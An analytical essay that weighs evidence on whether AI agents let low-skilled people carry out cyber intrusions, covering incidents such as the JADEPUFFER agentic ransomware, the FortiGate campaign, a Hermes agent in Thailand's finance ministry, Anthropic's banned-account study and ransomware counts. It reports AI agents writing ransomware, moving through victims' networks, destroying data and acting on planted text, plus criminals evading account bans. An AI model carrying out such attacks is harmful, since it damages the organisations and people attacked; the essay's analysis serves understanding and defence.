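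The same report describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic found that this person was experienced with Windows, Linux, web applications and databases. The attacker used Claude mainly for advice and programming.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code for espionage. Check Point Research (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no technical traces that others could look for in their own networks, and only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity. Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it provides little evidence about whether agents lower the skill needed for intrusion. A state-linked group already has people who can break into networks, so an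 agent mostly lets them work faster and on more targets.

A single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research regards this as a criminal use of much the same method. The evidence is better because researchers recovered the attacker's records. Over 34 sessions, the operator typed 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands. The news site Hackread attributes the findings to the research firm Gambit Security.

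That comes to about five commands for each prompt. The agent did most of the typing, but the operator intervened far more often than the AI Security Institute's staff did when they gave a model one objective and left it alone. The operator's skill can't be inferred from these figures, because the prompts may have been an expert's corrections or a beginner's questions about what to do next.

Trend Micro has reported two more agent-driven campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America, in which agents worked from first access to data theft. One may overlap with the Mexican case, so adding up the reports could count the same attacker twice.

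### A seller who could not write his product

Anthropic's 2025 report also covers a ransomware seller based in Britain, who had advertised on criminal forums since at least January of that year. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a tool that hid programs from antivirus software. The kit's price was close to the $777 LockBit had begun charging newcomers a month earlier, though LockBit also took a fifth of any ransom.

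A ransomware seller told Claude what to build, and Claude wrote the encryption and the features that helped the ransomware avoid detection. The seller then marketed it. Anthropic thinks the seller could not have written or fixed the difficult parts without AI.

Anthropic could see the seller's requests but couldn't tell how much the seller could have done without AI. Its report also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Heavy use of AI is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks skill. The seller's apparent inability to fix faults is somewhat better evidence.

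Anthropic judged the ransomware capable, but reported no buyers or victims. The seller's customers would also have had to break into a network themselves, which was the harder part of a LockBit affiliate's work. The NCSC did not consider ransomware hard to write. Claude therefore seems to have helped an unskilled person supply ransomware, which is a smaller change than helping one break into networks.

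### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, is the best-supported account of a low-skilled intruder. It describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attacker got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second check, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

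AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. Its evidence was unusually good because the attacker had left plans, notes and tools on a publicly accessible server. The notes record repeated failures against targets that had installed updates or closed off the relevant services. AWS found that the attacker could run standard tools but could not work out why an attempt had failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim.

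Even so, the attacker got well beyond the firewall at several organisations. AWS confirmed that in some cases the attacker copied the complete database of user passwords and then targeted the backup servers, as ransomware crews do before they encrypt anything. AWS reports no ransomware and no payments. It also doesn't say how many organisations were breached this deeply, and some of the 600 devices belonged to the same owner.

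This operation is evidence that agents lower the skill needed for intrusion, with two reservations. First, the attacker got in through weak passwords, which is an old method, and relied on well-known free tools once inside. Second, AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team, but that is a judgment about scale. Hughes and colleagues could reasonably answer that a patient beginner with borrowed scripts might have broken into some of the same networks, though probably fewer.

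The attacker also seems to have delegated little. According to AWS, AI models wrote the tools, drew up plans and supplied commands, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. This is much closer to taking advice from a chatbot than to using an agent. An agent is supposed to help with this difficulty, so an equally unskilled person with a good one might have got further.

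### Japanese teenagers and ChatGPT

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who used ChatGPT in cyberattacks, but two of the best-known suspects could already program.

Jiji Press's *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that a boy from Osaka took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, using a program he made with ChatGPT. He had been programming since primary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun, and he announced the attack in advance and reported on it live on social media. Police confirmed no misuse of the data. *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that police later arrested another suspect, who denied parts of the allegations.

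In November 2025 a 15-year-old cancelled 46,812 accounts on the anime streaming service Bandai Channel. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he began learning to program in about the fourth grade, found the vulnerability himself by studying the company's data traffic, and used ChatGPT to create the program for the attack. But Hiru News quotes him saying he wrote the original code himself and turned to ChatGPT because that code ran slowly. If that is true, he could have carried out the attack without AI, only more slowly.

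An earlier case offers more support for the idea that AI lowers the skill needed for intrusion. The Japan Times (2025) reported the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 who used a program made with ChatGPT to log in to other people's accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and take out new subscriptions. Police believe they obtained about 2,500 subscriptions in six months and sold them for about ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency.

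The boys had bought the passwords from someone on Telegram, so they depended on a criminal supplier for access and on AI for help with the program. One of them led the programming, but the report does not cover how much he already knew. As far as the published accounts show, the suspects in all three Japanese cases asked a chatbot for help with code and did the rest themselves, without an agent.

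### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model ran from end to end, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked its real target, a separate database server.

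The agent created an administrator account for itself, but the login failed. Within 31 seconds it issued a fix that deleted the faulty account and created another by a different method, and 11 seconds later the login worked. Clark argues that a human would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. The agent's code also contained comments explaining the purpose of each step, which people rarely write in commands they will use once.

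The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It later deleted whole databases. The victim could not have recovered the encrypted records even by paying, because the agent had generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. According to a comment in the code, the data had already gone to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

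Clark is also unsure whether the payment address belonged to the attacker. It matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, and the agent may have reproduced it from its training data. The address works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. If the agent reproduced it by mistake, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

Early coverage understated people's role in the attack. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) said there was "no human at the keyboard". Clark then clarified in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, supplied the servers that controlled it and chosen the victim.

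The agent also logged in to the database with a password that gave it full control, and Sysdig did not see the agent find that password on the victim's systems. CyberScoop reports this as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* says the human was involved, "just not in the technical execution". That understates the human's technical role if a person had to break in to get the password. If the operator bought it, this step took money and contacts instead of skill.

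Clark's evidence does not establish his conclusion that a person now needs only enough money for an agent, and no particular skill, to carry out a ransomware attack. Sysdig does not know who the operator was and could not see the agent's instructions, so an expert trying out a new tool might have left the same traces as a beginner. The lost key does not show that the operator was a beginner, because the agent made that mistake. At most, it suggests that the operator did not check the agent's work or did not care whether the victim could recover.

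The first server may not have belonged to a real company either. Clark mentions that the agent read and acted on text planted for it, and the server still had the same flaw when the attacker returned after Sysdig's report. Both details suggest that the server was a decoy that researchers were watching. If so, the agent would have met little resistance on its way in. Sysdig does, however, describe the database server as belonging to a real victim.

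The operator soon corrected the most damaging mistake. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the same operator returned to the Langflow server in July with purpose-built ransomware that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models. This version protected the encryption key so that the operator could restore a victim's files. When the agent's first attempt to install the ransomware failed, the agent wrote and revised a series of scripts in under five and a half minutes to find another way.

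The operator may have been more capable than the first attack suggested, may have had the agent write better software, or may have got the software from somebody else. Sysdig links the two attacks mainly through the contact address in the ransom notes, which does not help decide among these explanations.

Brandefense (2026) points out that everything known about the incident comes from one company's researchers. ZeroFox, another security company, considered such agents' output unreliable and likely to produce ransom demands that do not work. It also had not seen anyone selling a ready-made kit for attacks by agents. ZeroFox nevertheless expected the next such campaign to come from an unknown or little-regarded attacker. That would be consistent with agents lowering the skill needed for intrusion, but it is only a forecast.

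### Agents left to work alone

In two other cases from 2026, operators let agents act without approval. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes the first, an intrusion into Thailand's finance ministry. Between 9 and 13 July, Hunt.io, a security company, and Diachenko, an independent researcher, collected 585 files from a server that the attacker had left open to the internet during the intrusion. The files included stolen passwords, malware and logs from Hermes, a free open-source agent.

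Hermes had explored the ministry's machines, looked for ways to gain more control over them and searched a folder that included personnel records. Hunt.io says the agent largely drove the attack, but describes only five logs of the agent's work, two of which contain output from the same standard checking tool. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the attack the agent carried out.

The human had done a lot of preparation. The files contained custom malware for Windows and Linux, scripts written for particular machines in the ministry, and a list of likely passwords based on the names of its departments. AI could have written some of this, and such files are becoming weaker evidence of a person's skill. It is harder to explain how AI would have known the ministry's internal network, unless the agent had gathered that information earlier in the intrusion. Hunt.io could not establish how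 the attacker first got in, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent did this.

The attacker had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but the researchers found no sign that data had left the network. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reported later that month that the ministry had not acknowledged the incident. Thai cybersecurity officials announced stronger defences against AI agents without mentioning the incident.

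The second case allows a rough comparison between an agent and its operator. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who describes himself as a security researcher. He ran Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a May 2026 session, the agent chose vulnerabilities to exploit, downloaded attack code that others had published, and looked for targets. When its first choice yielded nothing, it researched other vulnerabilities and switched to a more promising one.

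All the agent's attacks failed. It found three systems running vulnerable versions of one program, but only one exposed the web forms that the attack needed, and all of those forms required a login. The attacker himself used conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. He and the agent attacked different products, so the results do not prove that he was better at the same task. But a novice who depended on this agent would not have broken into any systems.

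Unit 42 emphasises that the agent came close to succeeding, because less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable to its attacks. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. But when the attacker asked the agent to start a file server, it shared his home folder on the internet, which exposed the whole operation. He missed the mistake even though he had been careful to hide his activity elsewhere, and a less experienced user would have been even less likely to notice it.

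The Record also mentions an intrusion that may have involved no human attacker. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by an agent that turned out to belong to OpenAI. The agent used stolen credentials and two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The breach is strong evidence that an agent can do difficult technical work against a real company. But an AI developer was running the agent, so the breach does not show what a novice could do with a commercial subscription.

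### What the cases prove

| Case | Operator's skill | What AI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations | Probably high | Agent worked inside networks | Stolen data, ransom demands |
| Mexican agencies | Unclear | Agent ran 5,317 commands | Stolen records |
| FortiGate devices | Low to medium | Models wrote tools and plans | Several networks deeply compromised |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | Unknown | Agent ran most of the attack | Destroyed data |
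| Thai finance ministry | Probably high | Agent explored the network | Several systems compromised |
| Kaikatsu Club | High for his age | Chatbot helped write a program | 7.25 million records taken |

None of these cases involves both a proven novice and an agent that carried out the intrusion. Help Net Security's 2026 report of a low-skilled attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seems to come closer, though a low-skilled attacker is not necessarily a novice. One well-documented case would prove that a novice can break into systems using such an agent. The evidence so far makes this likely, especially against neglected systems, because the FortiGate attacker needed little skill and the JADEPUFFER agent could correct its own errors.

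A collection of successes cannot show how common such attacks are, because nobody knows how many people tried and failed. The public cases are also an unusual sample. The FortiGate attacker, the Thai ministry's attacker and the man Unit 42 studied all came to light because someone, or an agent, had left files exposed on the internet. Careful attackers would be missing from this record, as would those whose agents left no obvious signs of AI.

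Many of the investigators also have something to sell. Hunt.io's report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration, and Unit 42 and AWS recommend their companies' security products. A report of misuse embarrasses Anthropic but also advertises how capable its models are. These interests don't make the incidents false, but they are a reason to trust the observed outcomes, such as the 1,342 encrypted records, more than broad claims about what they mean for the minimum skill an intrusion requires.

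The hardest thing to establish is what the attacker would have done without AI. A company that finds an attacker's files can see which tools he used, but usually not his education or earlier attempts. Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts covers far more people, but its grades are still based on their behaviour while using Claude. Police can find out more, as they did in the Kaikatsu and Bandai cases, where they learned when the suspects had started programming and, in one case, that the suspect had won a prize. These details made the attacks look much less like the work of novices. Similar details about the people behind the FortiGate and JADEPUFFER attacks would be more useful than another analysis of the code.

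## Whether the number and kind of attackers have changed

Individual cases cannot show whether novices now make up a larger share of attackers, and nobody has counted attackers by skill level over several years. Anthropic's study of the accounts it banned and the British academics' study of criminal forums come closest, but they seem to support opposite conclusions. Counts of ransomware groups, breaches and arrests include very little information about skill.

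### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 such actions. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and was refused would have left little to record, so the sample probably leans towards people who persisted and got some help.

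The researchers gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts. Up to 35 points depend on the user, including how clearly malicious and how technically sophisticated they seemed. Up to 35 more depend on how much the model could help with the request and how the user accessed the model, with Claude Code and direct access from the user's own software scoring highest. The last 30 are for actual or potential harm, as judged by Anthropic's investigators and automated filters.

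Security analysts more often multiply such factors, which gives a score of zero if any one is missing. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that someone who built working malware would still score highly even if nobody had found a victim. A person who never attacked anyone can therefore get a high score.

Claude's grade for each user's sophistication combines the user's own skill with the expertise the work required. A novice who asked for something difficult and got it might therefore look more skilled than he was. That would make it harder to identify the low-skilled attackers whom AI agents may be enabling.

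### Why more accounts counted as risky

About 33% of the accounts from the first six months scored as medium risk or higher, compared with 56% from the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

The scores may have risen only modestly. If they formed a bell curve of constant width, the average would have needed to rise by only about 0.6 standard deviations to move that many accounts over the threshold. With a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, that would be about six points out of 100.

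Several things besides a change in the attackers could have raised the score by six points. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed, by catching serious users the company would have missed earlier. Claude also improved during the year, and part of the score measures how much the model can help, so the same request from the same person could have scored higher in the later period. Scores would also have risen if more of the later users chose Claude Code. The published analysis does not show how much of the rise came from each cause.

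The techniques people used Claude for changed less than the scores. The median account used it for 16 techniques in each half of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Attempts to list the user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This is a shift towards work inside victims' networks, as Anthropic says, but it is fairly small.

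The study also reports that more users of low and moderate skill attempted live operations, but it gives no number. That number would be more useful for judging the minimum skill needed than the rise from 33% to 56%, which combines users of every skill level.

The study also does not establish its claim that the total number of attackers using AI has grown, because its evidence consists of shares of a selected group of accounts. Even a full count of bans would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic was gaining customers and a banned user can return under another name. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts on criminal forums, along with requests for help evading bans.

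### Skill and risk

The users' graded skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score. Guru and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

At face value, this supports Schneier's view that ability no longer depends on skill. If unskilled users were limited to harmless experiments, the correlation should have been much stronger.

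However, the way Anthropic chose the accounts could have weakened the correlation. Novices who made no progress with Claude probably left too little detail to be included in the study. The remaining novices would be unusually successful, and so look more like experts than novices in general do. Errors in Claude's grading would also have pulled the correlation towards zero.

Because the scores do not measure success, two people who asked for the same help in taking over a server might receive similar scores, even if only the experienced person could take it over.

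### Agent users and chat users

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk profile among people who used only the chat interface, only direct access through software, or only agentic coding tools. If delegation matters as much as its proponents think, the people who used agents should look more dangerous than those who only chatted, especially since the scoring gives extra points for using an agent.

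The result counts against the simplest version of the delegation argument, in which anyone who switches from a chatbot to an agent becomes much more dangerous. But only about 166 accounts never used Claude Code, and they were split between chat and software access, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. People who only chatted may also have had to do something especially alarming before Anthropic gathered enough detail to include them.

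The 80% figure greatly overstates how many people left an intrusion to an agent, because people can use Claude Code without delegating the break-in to it. For example, a programmer might have it write malware on his own computer and then attack by hand. In the study, 69% of users had Claude help develop malware or other tools, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement.

The 54 users who sought help with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Anthropic calls seeking this help the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which gives such activities the most weight.

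A better test would compare people who let an agent run commands inside a victim's network with people who asked a chatbot what to type there. The interface a person used is not enough to show which group they belong to. The test would also have to record whether each attack succeeded, since agents can read errors and try again, which should help most with completing an attack.

### What the forum researchers read

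Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of forum posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept every thread with a match. They then removed threads begun before November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, which left 97,895 threads running up to 10 December 2025.

Two of the researchers closely read 3,203 of these. They drew 300 at random, spread over time and across forums, and another 300 from threads that software had grouped by topic. An AI model running on their own computers picked out the other 2,603 as being about vibe coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours on the copied forum pages to see the posts in their original setting.

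The researchers also asked the model to mark threads in which someone described overcoming a barrier with AI, which would have been direct evidence of uplift. It marked 106 threads, but its specific labels were almost always wrong. About 80% of the threads it selected did concern AI and coding, so the researchers used it to find relevant threads and judged the content themselves.

The selected threads alone would have given a misleading picture of the forums, because the random samples showed common uses of AI that the model had missed. But this bias makes the negative findings about skill more convincing, because the researchers concentrated on discussions of AI-assisted coding and still found no credible account of AI discovering a new vulnerability or meaningfully improving malware. They also found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with the unrestricted chatbots sold to criminals.

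People who could already program benefited, mostly by saving time on ordinary tasks. In 2024 one forum member warned that a user without basic knowledge of code would not know which part had broken, or even how to ask ChatGPT to fix it. That was a good objection to copying code from a chatbot, but it applies less to an agent, which runs the code and reads the error itself.

The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. If all the extra threads were new, the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. Some of the extra threads may be older ones that were added to the collection late, and search words such as "model" and "prompt" also match unrelated conversations. Even so, interest in AI probably grew a great deal.

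From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as lawful programmers did. They mainly used it for the general software that an illegal business needs. Newcomers complained a lot, and the researchers concluded that getting anything useful from the tools still took substantial expertise. Other members announced finished AI-assisted projects, then complained that they could not make money from them. The limited discussion of agents was mostly about dull administrative work and running automated accounts.

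The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier years. The researchers read only 575 threads from the extended sample, and the AI model had selected 548 of them. At most 27 therefore came only from the other sampling methods, which had been used to check for the model's bias.

The newcomers' complaints are also ambiguous. They suggest that the tools disappoint many beginners, but also that a noticeable number of beginners are trying them. The complaints leave out newcomers whose agents do what they want, since they have no problem to post about.

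Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums give a limited view of crime. Their data leave out invitation-only groups, people who talk only in private, and people who never join a forum. Some communities may also have moved to services such as Telegram and Discord. The researchers' argument that successful users would have advertised their methods is weakest for someone who only wants to attack a former employer once.

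### How both findings can be true

Anthropic found unskilled users doing risky work, while the forum researchers found beginners getting little from AI. Both findings could be accurate. If 1,000 newcomers tried to use an agent in an attack and 50 made progress, the forums would fill with complaints from the other 950, while Anthropic's sample would consist mainly of the 50. Neither source would be enough to calculate the 5% success rate.

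The two groups of researchers also define usefulness differently. A person who gets Claude to produce working malware can receive a high risk score the same day. Most of these projects fail by the standards of forum members, who judge the same program by whether it gets past antivirus software, whether anyone will buy it and whether it still works the next month.

The two studies also found different uses of AI. Most of Anthropic's banned users had Claude write malware or other tools. On the forums, at least until the end of 2025, people mainly used AI for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud, often to produce text and images. In both studies, relatively few people discussed or attempted intrusions in which an agent works inside the victim's network. Neither study supports the claim that a large share of cybercriminals had handed whole attacks over to agents by mid-2026.

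Researchers disagree about whether skill still matters. Guru and colleagues say it no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, while Hughes and colleagues say AI mostly makes skilled people more productive. The forum researchers have better evidence about ordinary users, because they could see people failing, but Anthropic has better evidence about rare successes. Even a low success rate would lower the minimum skill needed, and could produce many new attackers if enough people tried.

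### Ransomware groups and their victims

Security companies count the victims whom ransomware gangs name on their leak sites, and these counts do not depend on anyone's AI records. Check Point has published them every quarter, including in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026*. The latest quarter's figures come from two news articles about the company's report, Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) and Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026). The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

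| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | Share of the ten largest groups | Victims of all other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% | about 310 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% | about 700 |
| January–March 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% | about 610 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% | about 900 |
| July–September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% | about 1,440 |

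All of the growth in listed victims during 2026 came from outside the ten largest groups. Those ten listed about 1,510 victims in the first quarter and about 1,390 in the third, while the number listed by other groups more than doubled. In the third quarter, 42 groups named victims for the first time, compared with 14 a year earlier. This is roughly what one would expect if starting a ransomware group had become easier, and the change began just after the forum researchers saw criminals adopting Claude in large numbers.

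Other companies' totals for the third quarter are similar. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks, and *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000. The companies probably read many of the same websites, so their agreement is better evidence that they counted correctly than that the gangs told the truth.

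The number of groups had also risen and fallen before AI could have had much effect. It grew from 51 to 85 between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, when few criminals seem to have used agents, and then dropped to 71. Check Point Research describes a recurring cycle in which police break up a large programme, its affiliates scatter, and the surviving groups absorb them. Some of the new names in 2026 may come from the same cycle.

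A new group may also consist of experienced people. The Gentlemen listed no victims in August 2025 but was the third most active group by early 2026 and the second by the autumn. Its founder had worked for Embargo, LockBit and Medusa before joining another large programme, Qilin, which he left after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. The group also controlled about 14,700 firewalls it had broken into, many of them probably before it launched.

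Check Point Research says leaked chats from The Gentlemen showed "how little it now takes" to build a leading ransomware business. That may be true of money or staff, but the group would be a poor example of how little skill is needed, because its founder was already experienced.

Many of the new groups are short-lived. Of the 91 groups active in the second quarter of 2026, 25 named no victims in the third. According to Pogorelec, a newcomer called Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September. DeadLock published most of its victims in one batch, so they were counted in the record quarter although the attacks were apparently older. One large campaign can also distort the figures. In early 2025 an established gang, Cl0p, added about 390 victims at once by exploiting a flaw in one widely used product.

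LockBit's decline suggests that the cost of entry was not the main barrier for newcomers. Check Point Research reports that the version LockBit launched in September 2025 asked new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500. The group listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, then fewer in each of the next two quarters, and dropped out of the ten largest groups. This evidence is imperfect because LockBit's reputation had suffered, and Pogorelec's article reports researchers' suggestion that its former affiliates had settled into rival groups.

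More victims are refusing to pay, which also raises the count because gangs generally list those who do not pay. This cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose 30% of victims paid at the start of 2026 and gangs listed all the others. For the total to rise from 2,122 to 2,830 without more attacks, the share who paid would have had to fall to about 7% within six months.

According to Davison, the median ransom paid rose by 167% in the third quarter to $400,000, while the average fell by 45% to just over $1 million. If many novices had been collecting small sums from small businesses, the median should have fallen. But these figures exclude novices who never collected anything, so the rise is better evidence of who gets paid than of who attacks.

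Some of the new extortion takes little technical skill even without AI. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by the ransomware response company Coveware, warns that several groups are phoning and emailing senior partners at law firms to trick them into exposing data, rather than breaking through the firms' defences. People who are good at deceiving others by phone can join such a group with or without an AI agent, and counts of victims may include theirs alongside those of skilled intruders.

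Most likely, more groups are attacking and small groups account for the increase. The counts do not show how many members of these groups are new to crime, and a veteran founded the best-documented new group.

### Verizon's breach report

The 2026 edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's annual study of data breaches draws on more than 22,000 breaches, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The data end on 31 October 2025, so they cannot show the effects of the agents that criminals began using in 2026.

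*2026 Verizon DBIR* (Underhill, 2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by using stolen credentials in 13%. It was the first time that flaws were the most common way in. Exploiting a flaw usually takes more technical skill than using a stolen password, so this could mean that attackers had become more skilled or found tools that replaced the skill.

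Slower patching by defenders may be the cause instead. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* notes that the median time organisations took to install a security update grew by 11 days. If systems stay vulnerable for longer, the same attackers with the same tools will break into more of them. A few groups exploiting one popular product can also account for many breaches, as in the Cl0p campaign.

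Verizon's findings on AI come from the same records as Anthropic's, so they are not independent support for them. Guru and colleagues say in a footnote that they gave Verizon 11 months of data and then added a twelfth month for their own study. This is why the medians are so close. The median user sought help with 15 techniques in Verizon's report and 16 in Anthropic's.

Verizon concludes more cautiously from the data that AI's main effect is "currently operational", because it automates and expands the use of techniques that defenders already know how to detect (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). That would let existing attackers do more, and it could also help novices, who mostly need to get familiar methods working.

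### The people police arrest

Arrest records have an advantage over the other sources because police know who the suspects are. But The Hacker News (2026), in an article about a study by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, says it knows of no public summary of police actions worldwide. The company therefore collected 418 publicly announced actions from 2021 to mid-2025 and added what personal details it could find.

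People aged 35 to 44 made up 37% of the offenders, the largest share of any age group. National Technology News' *Cybercrime increases in sophistication as hackers age, according to new research* says middle-aged hackers commit "the vast majority" of cybercrime, but 37% is less than half. The most common offence in this age group was extortion, at 22%. Charl van der Walt, who leads research at Orange Cyberdefense, thinks attention to teenage hackers may have created a false impression of how old cybercriminals are.

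The figures describe the people police chose to pursue and publicise. Investigators have good reason to focus on profitable gangs, whose leaders are likely to be older. Help Net Security's *The people behind cyber extortion are often in their forties* also points out that many announcements reveal little about the suspects. Age is only a rough guide to skill, since a 40-year-old may have bought everything he used and a 17-year-old may have been programming for ten years.

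The collection ends before criminals adopted agents widely, so it is only a baseline. Even a newer collection might miss a recent change, because large investigations take years. Novices might reach the courts sooner than professionals if they make more mistakes, and a jump in arrests of inexperienced people would then be an early sign that more of them were attacking.

Figures from Spain show no such jump in 2025. La Moncloa's *In 2025, cybercrime accounted for almost 20% of all crime in Spain* (2026), a government summary, reports that police arrested or investigated 19,876 people for cybercrime, 2.9% more than the year before. The number of victims rose by 9.3%. Cases of interference with data and computer systems, which are closer to intrusion than most of the cybercrimes counted, fell by 8%. The increase in suspects may just reflect better police work, since police solved 11.4% more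 cases.

A few arrests in the autumn of 2026 involved younger people. Pogorelec reports that Spanish and German police, working with Europol, dismantled the KillSec ransomware operation and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16. Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old whom they linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft group. The two suspects' ages don't show how much they knew about computers, since even a teenager can be highly skilled, like the Japanese boy who had won a cybersecurity prize.

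## Which steps of a criminal intrusion remain hard

Since nobody has counted attackers by skill, another way to judge the minimum skill needed is to go through a for-profit intrusion step by step and see what a person with an agent still has to do. The table compares agents with the services that criminals used to rent.

| Step | What rented services supplied | What agents have supplied | What is left to the person |
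|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for tools | Exploit kits for about $400; ransomware for 20% of each ransom | All of RAND's challenges for under $20; AISI's hardest network for a median of $168 | The bill, including failed attempts |
| Trusting the supplier | Sellers who might cheat, and who often vetted customers | A lawful company that delivers, but keeps records and bans criminals | Getting and keeping access |
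| Getting in | Automatic attacks on browsers; access for sale from brokers | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Choosing a victim |
| Getting help when something fails | Updates and customer support | Reading errors, retrying, repairing tools | Noticing stalls and false successes |
| Moving through the network | Training material in some programmes; hackers for hire | Most of the work in tests, and some of it in real intrusions | Little, if the agent succeeds |
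| Facing defenders who respond | Malware that antivirus programs did not recognise | Mixed results, with complete failure against some AI defenders | Judging the risk and finding weaker victims |
| Stealing or encrypting data | Ready-made ransomware | Working ransomware, though one agent lost the key | Making sure the victim could recover the files |
| Negotiating | A website for exchanging messages | Estimates of what victims could pay; ransom notes | Convincing the victim and agreeing a price |
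| Cashing out | Stolen card details, guides and currency exchange | Little or nothing in published tests | Almost everything |
| Avoiding arrest | Servers and web addresses that the supplier had registered | Little or nothing, and one agent exposed its operator | Almost everything |

### Price, trust and help

Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest practice network, took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. That cost is an eighth of the median price for renting an exploit kit on the Russian forum Allodi studied, and an AI company takes no share of the ransom. But the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. A criminal relying on the older GPT-5.6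 Sol, which failed every time, would have paid for the runs without completing the intrusion.

*Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, explains that buyers of criminal services had to find a seller in forums full of scams, pay for an often expensive kit, make it work, and then cash out. A person who subscribes to a commercial AI agent avoids most of these steps but still has to cash out.

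Anyone who cannot get or keep an account again faces the problem of trusting a supplier. Hughes and colleagues noticed an increase in obvious scams on criminal forums in the first half of 2026, many of them fake offers of resold access to Claude. A beginner whose account has been closed may therefore face much the same risk as customers of the Incognito kit, whose supplier could secretly take some of their visitors.

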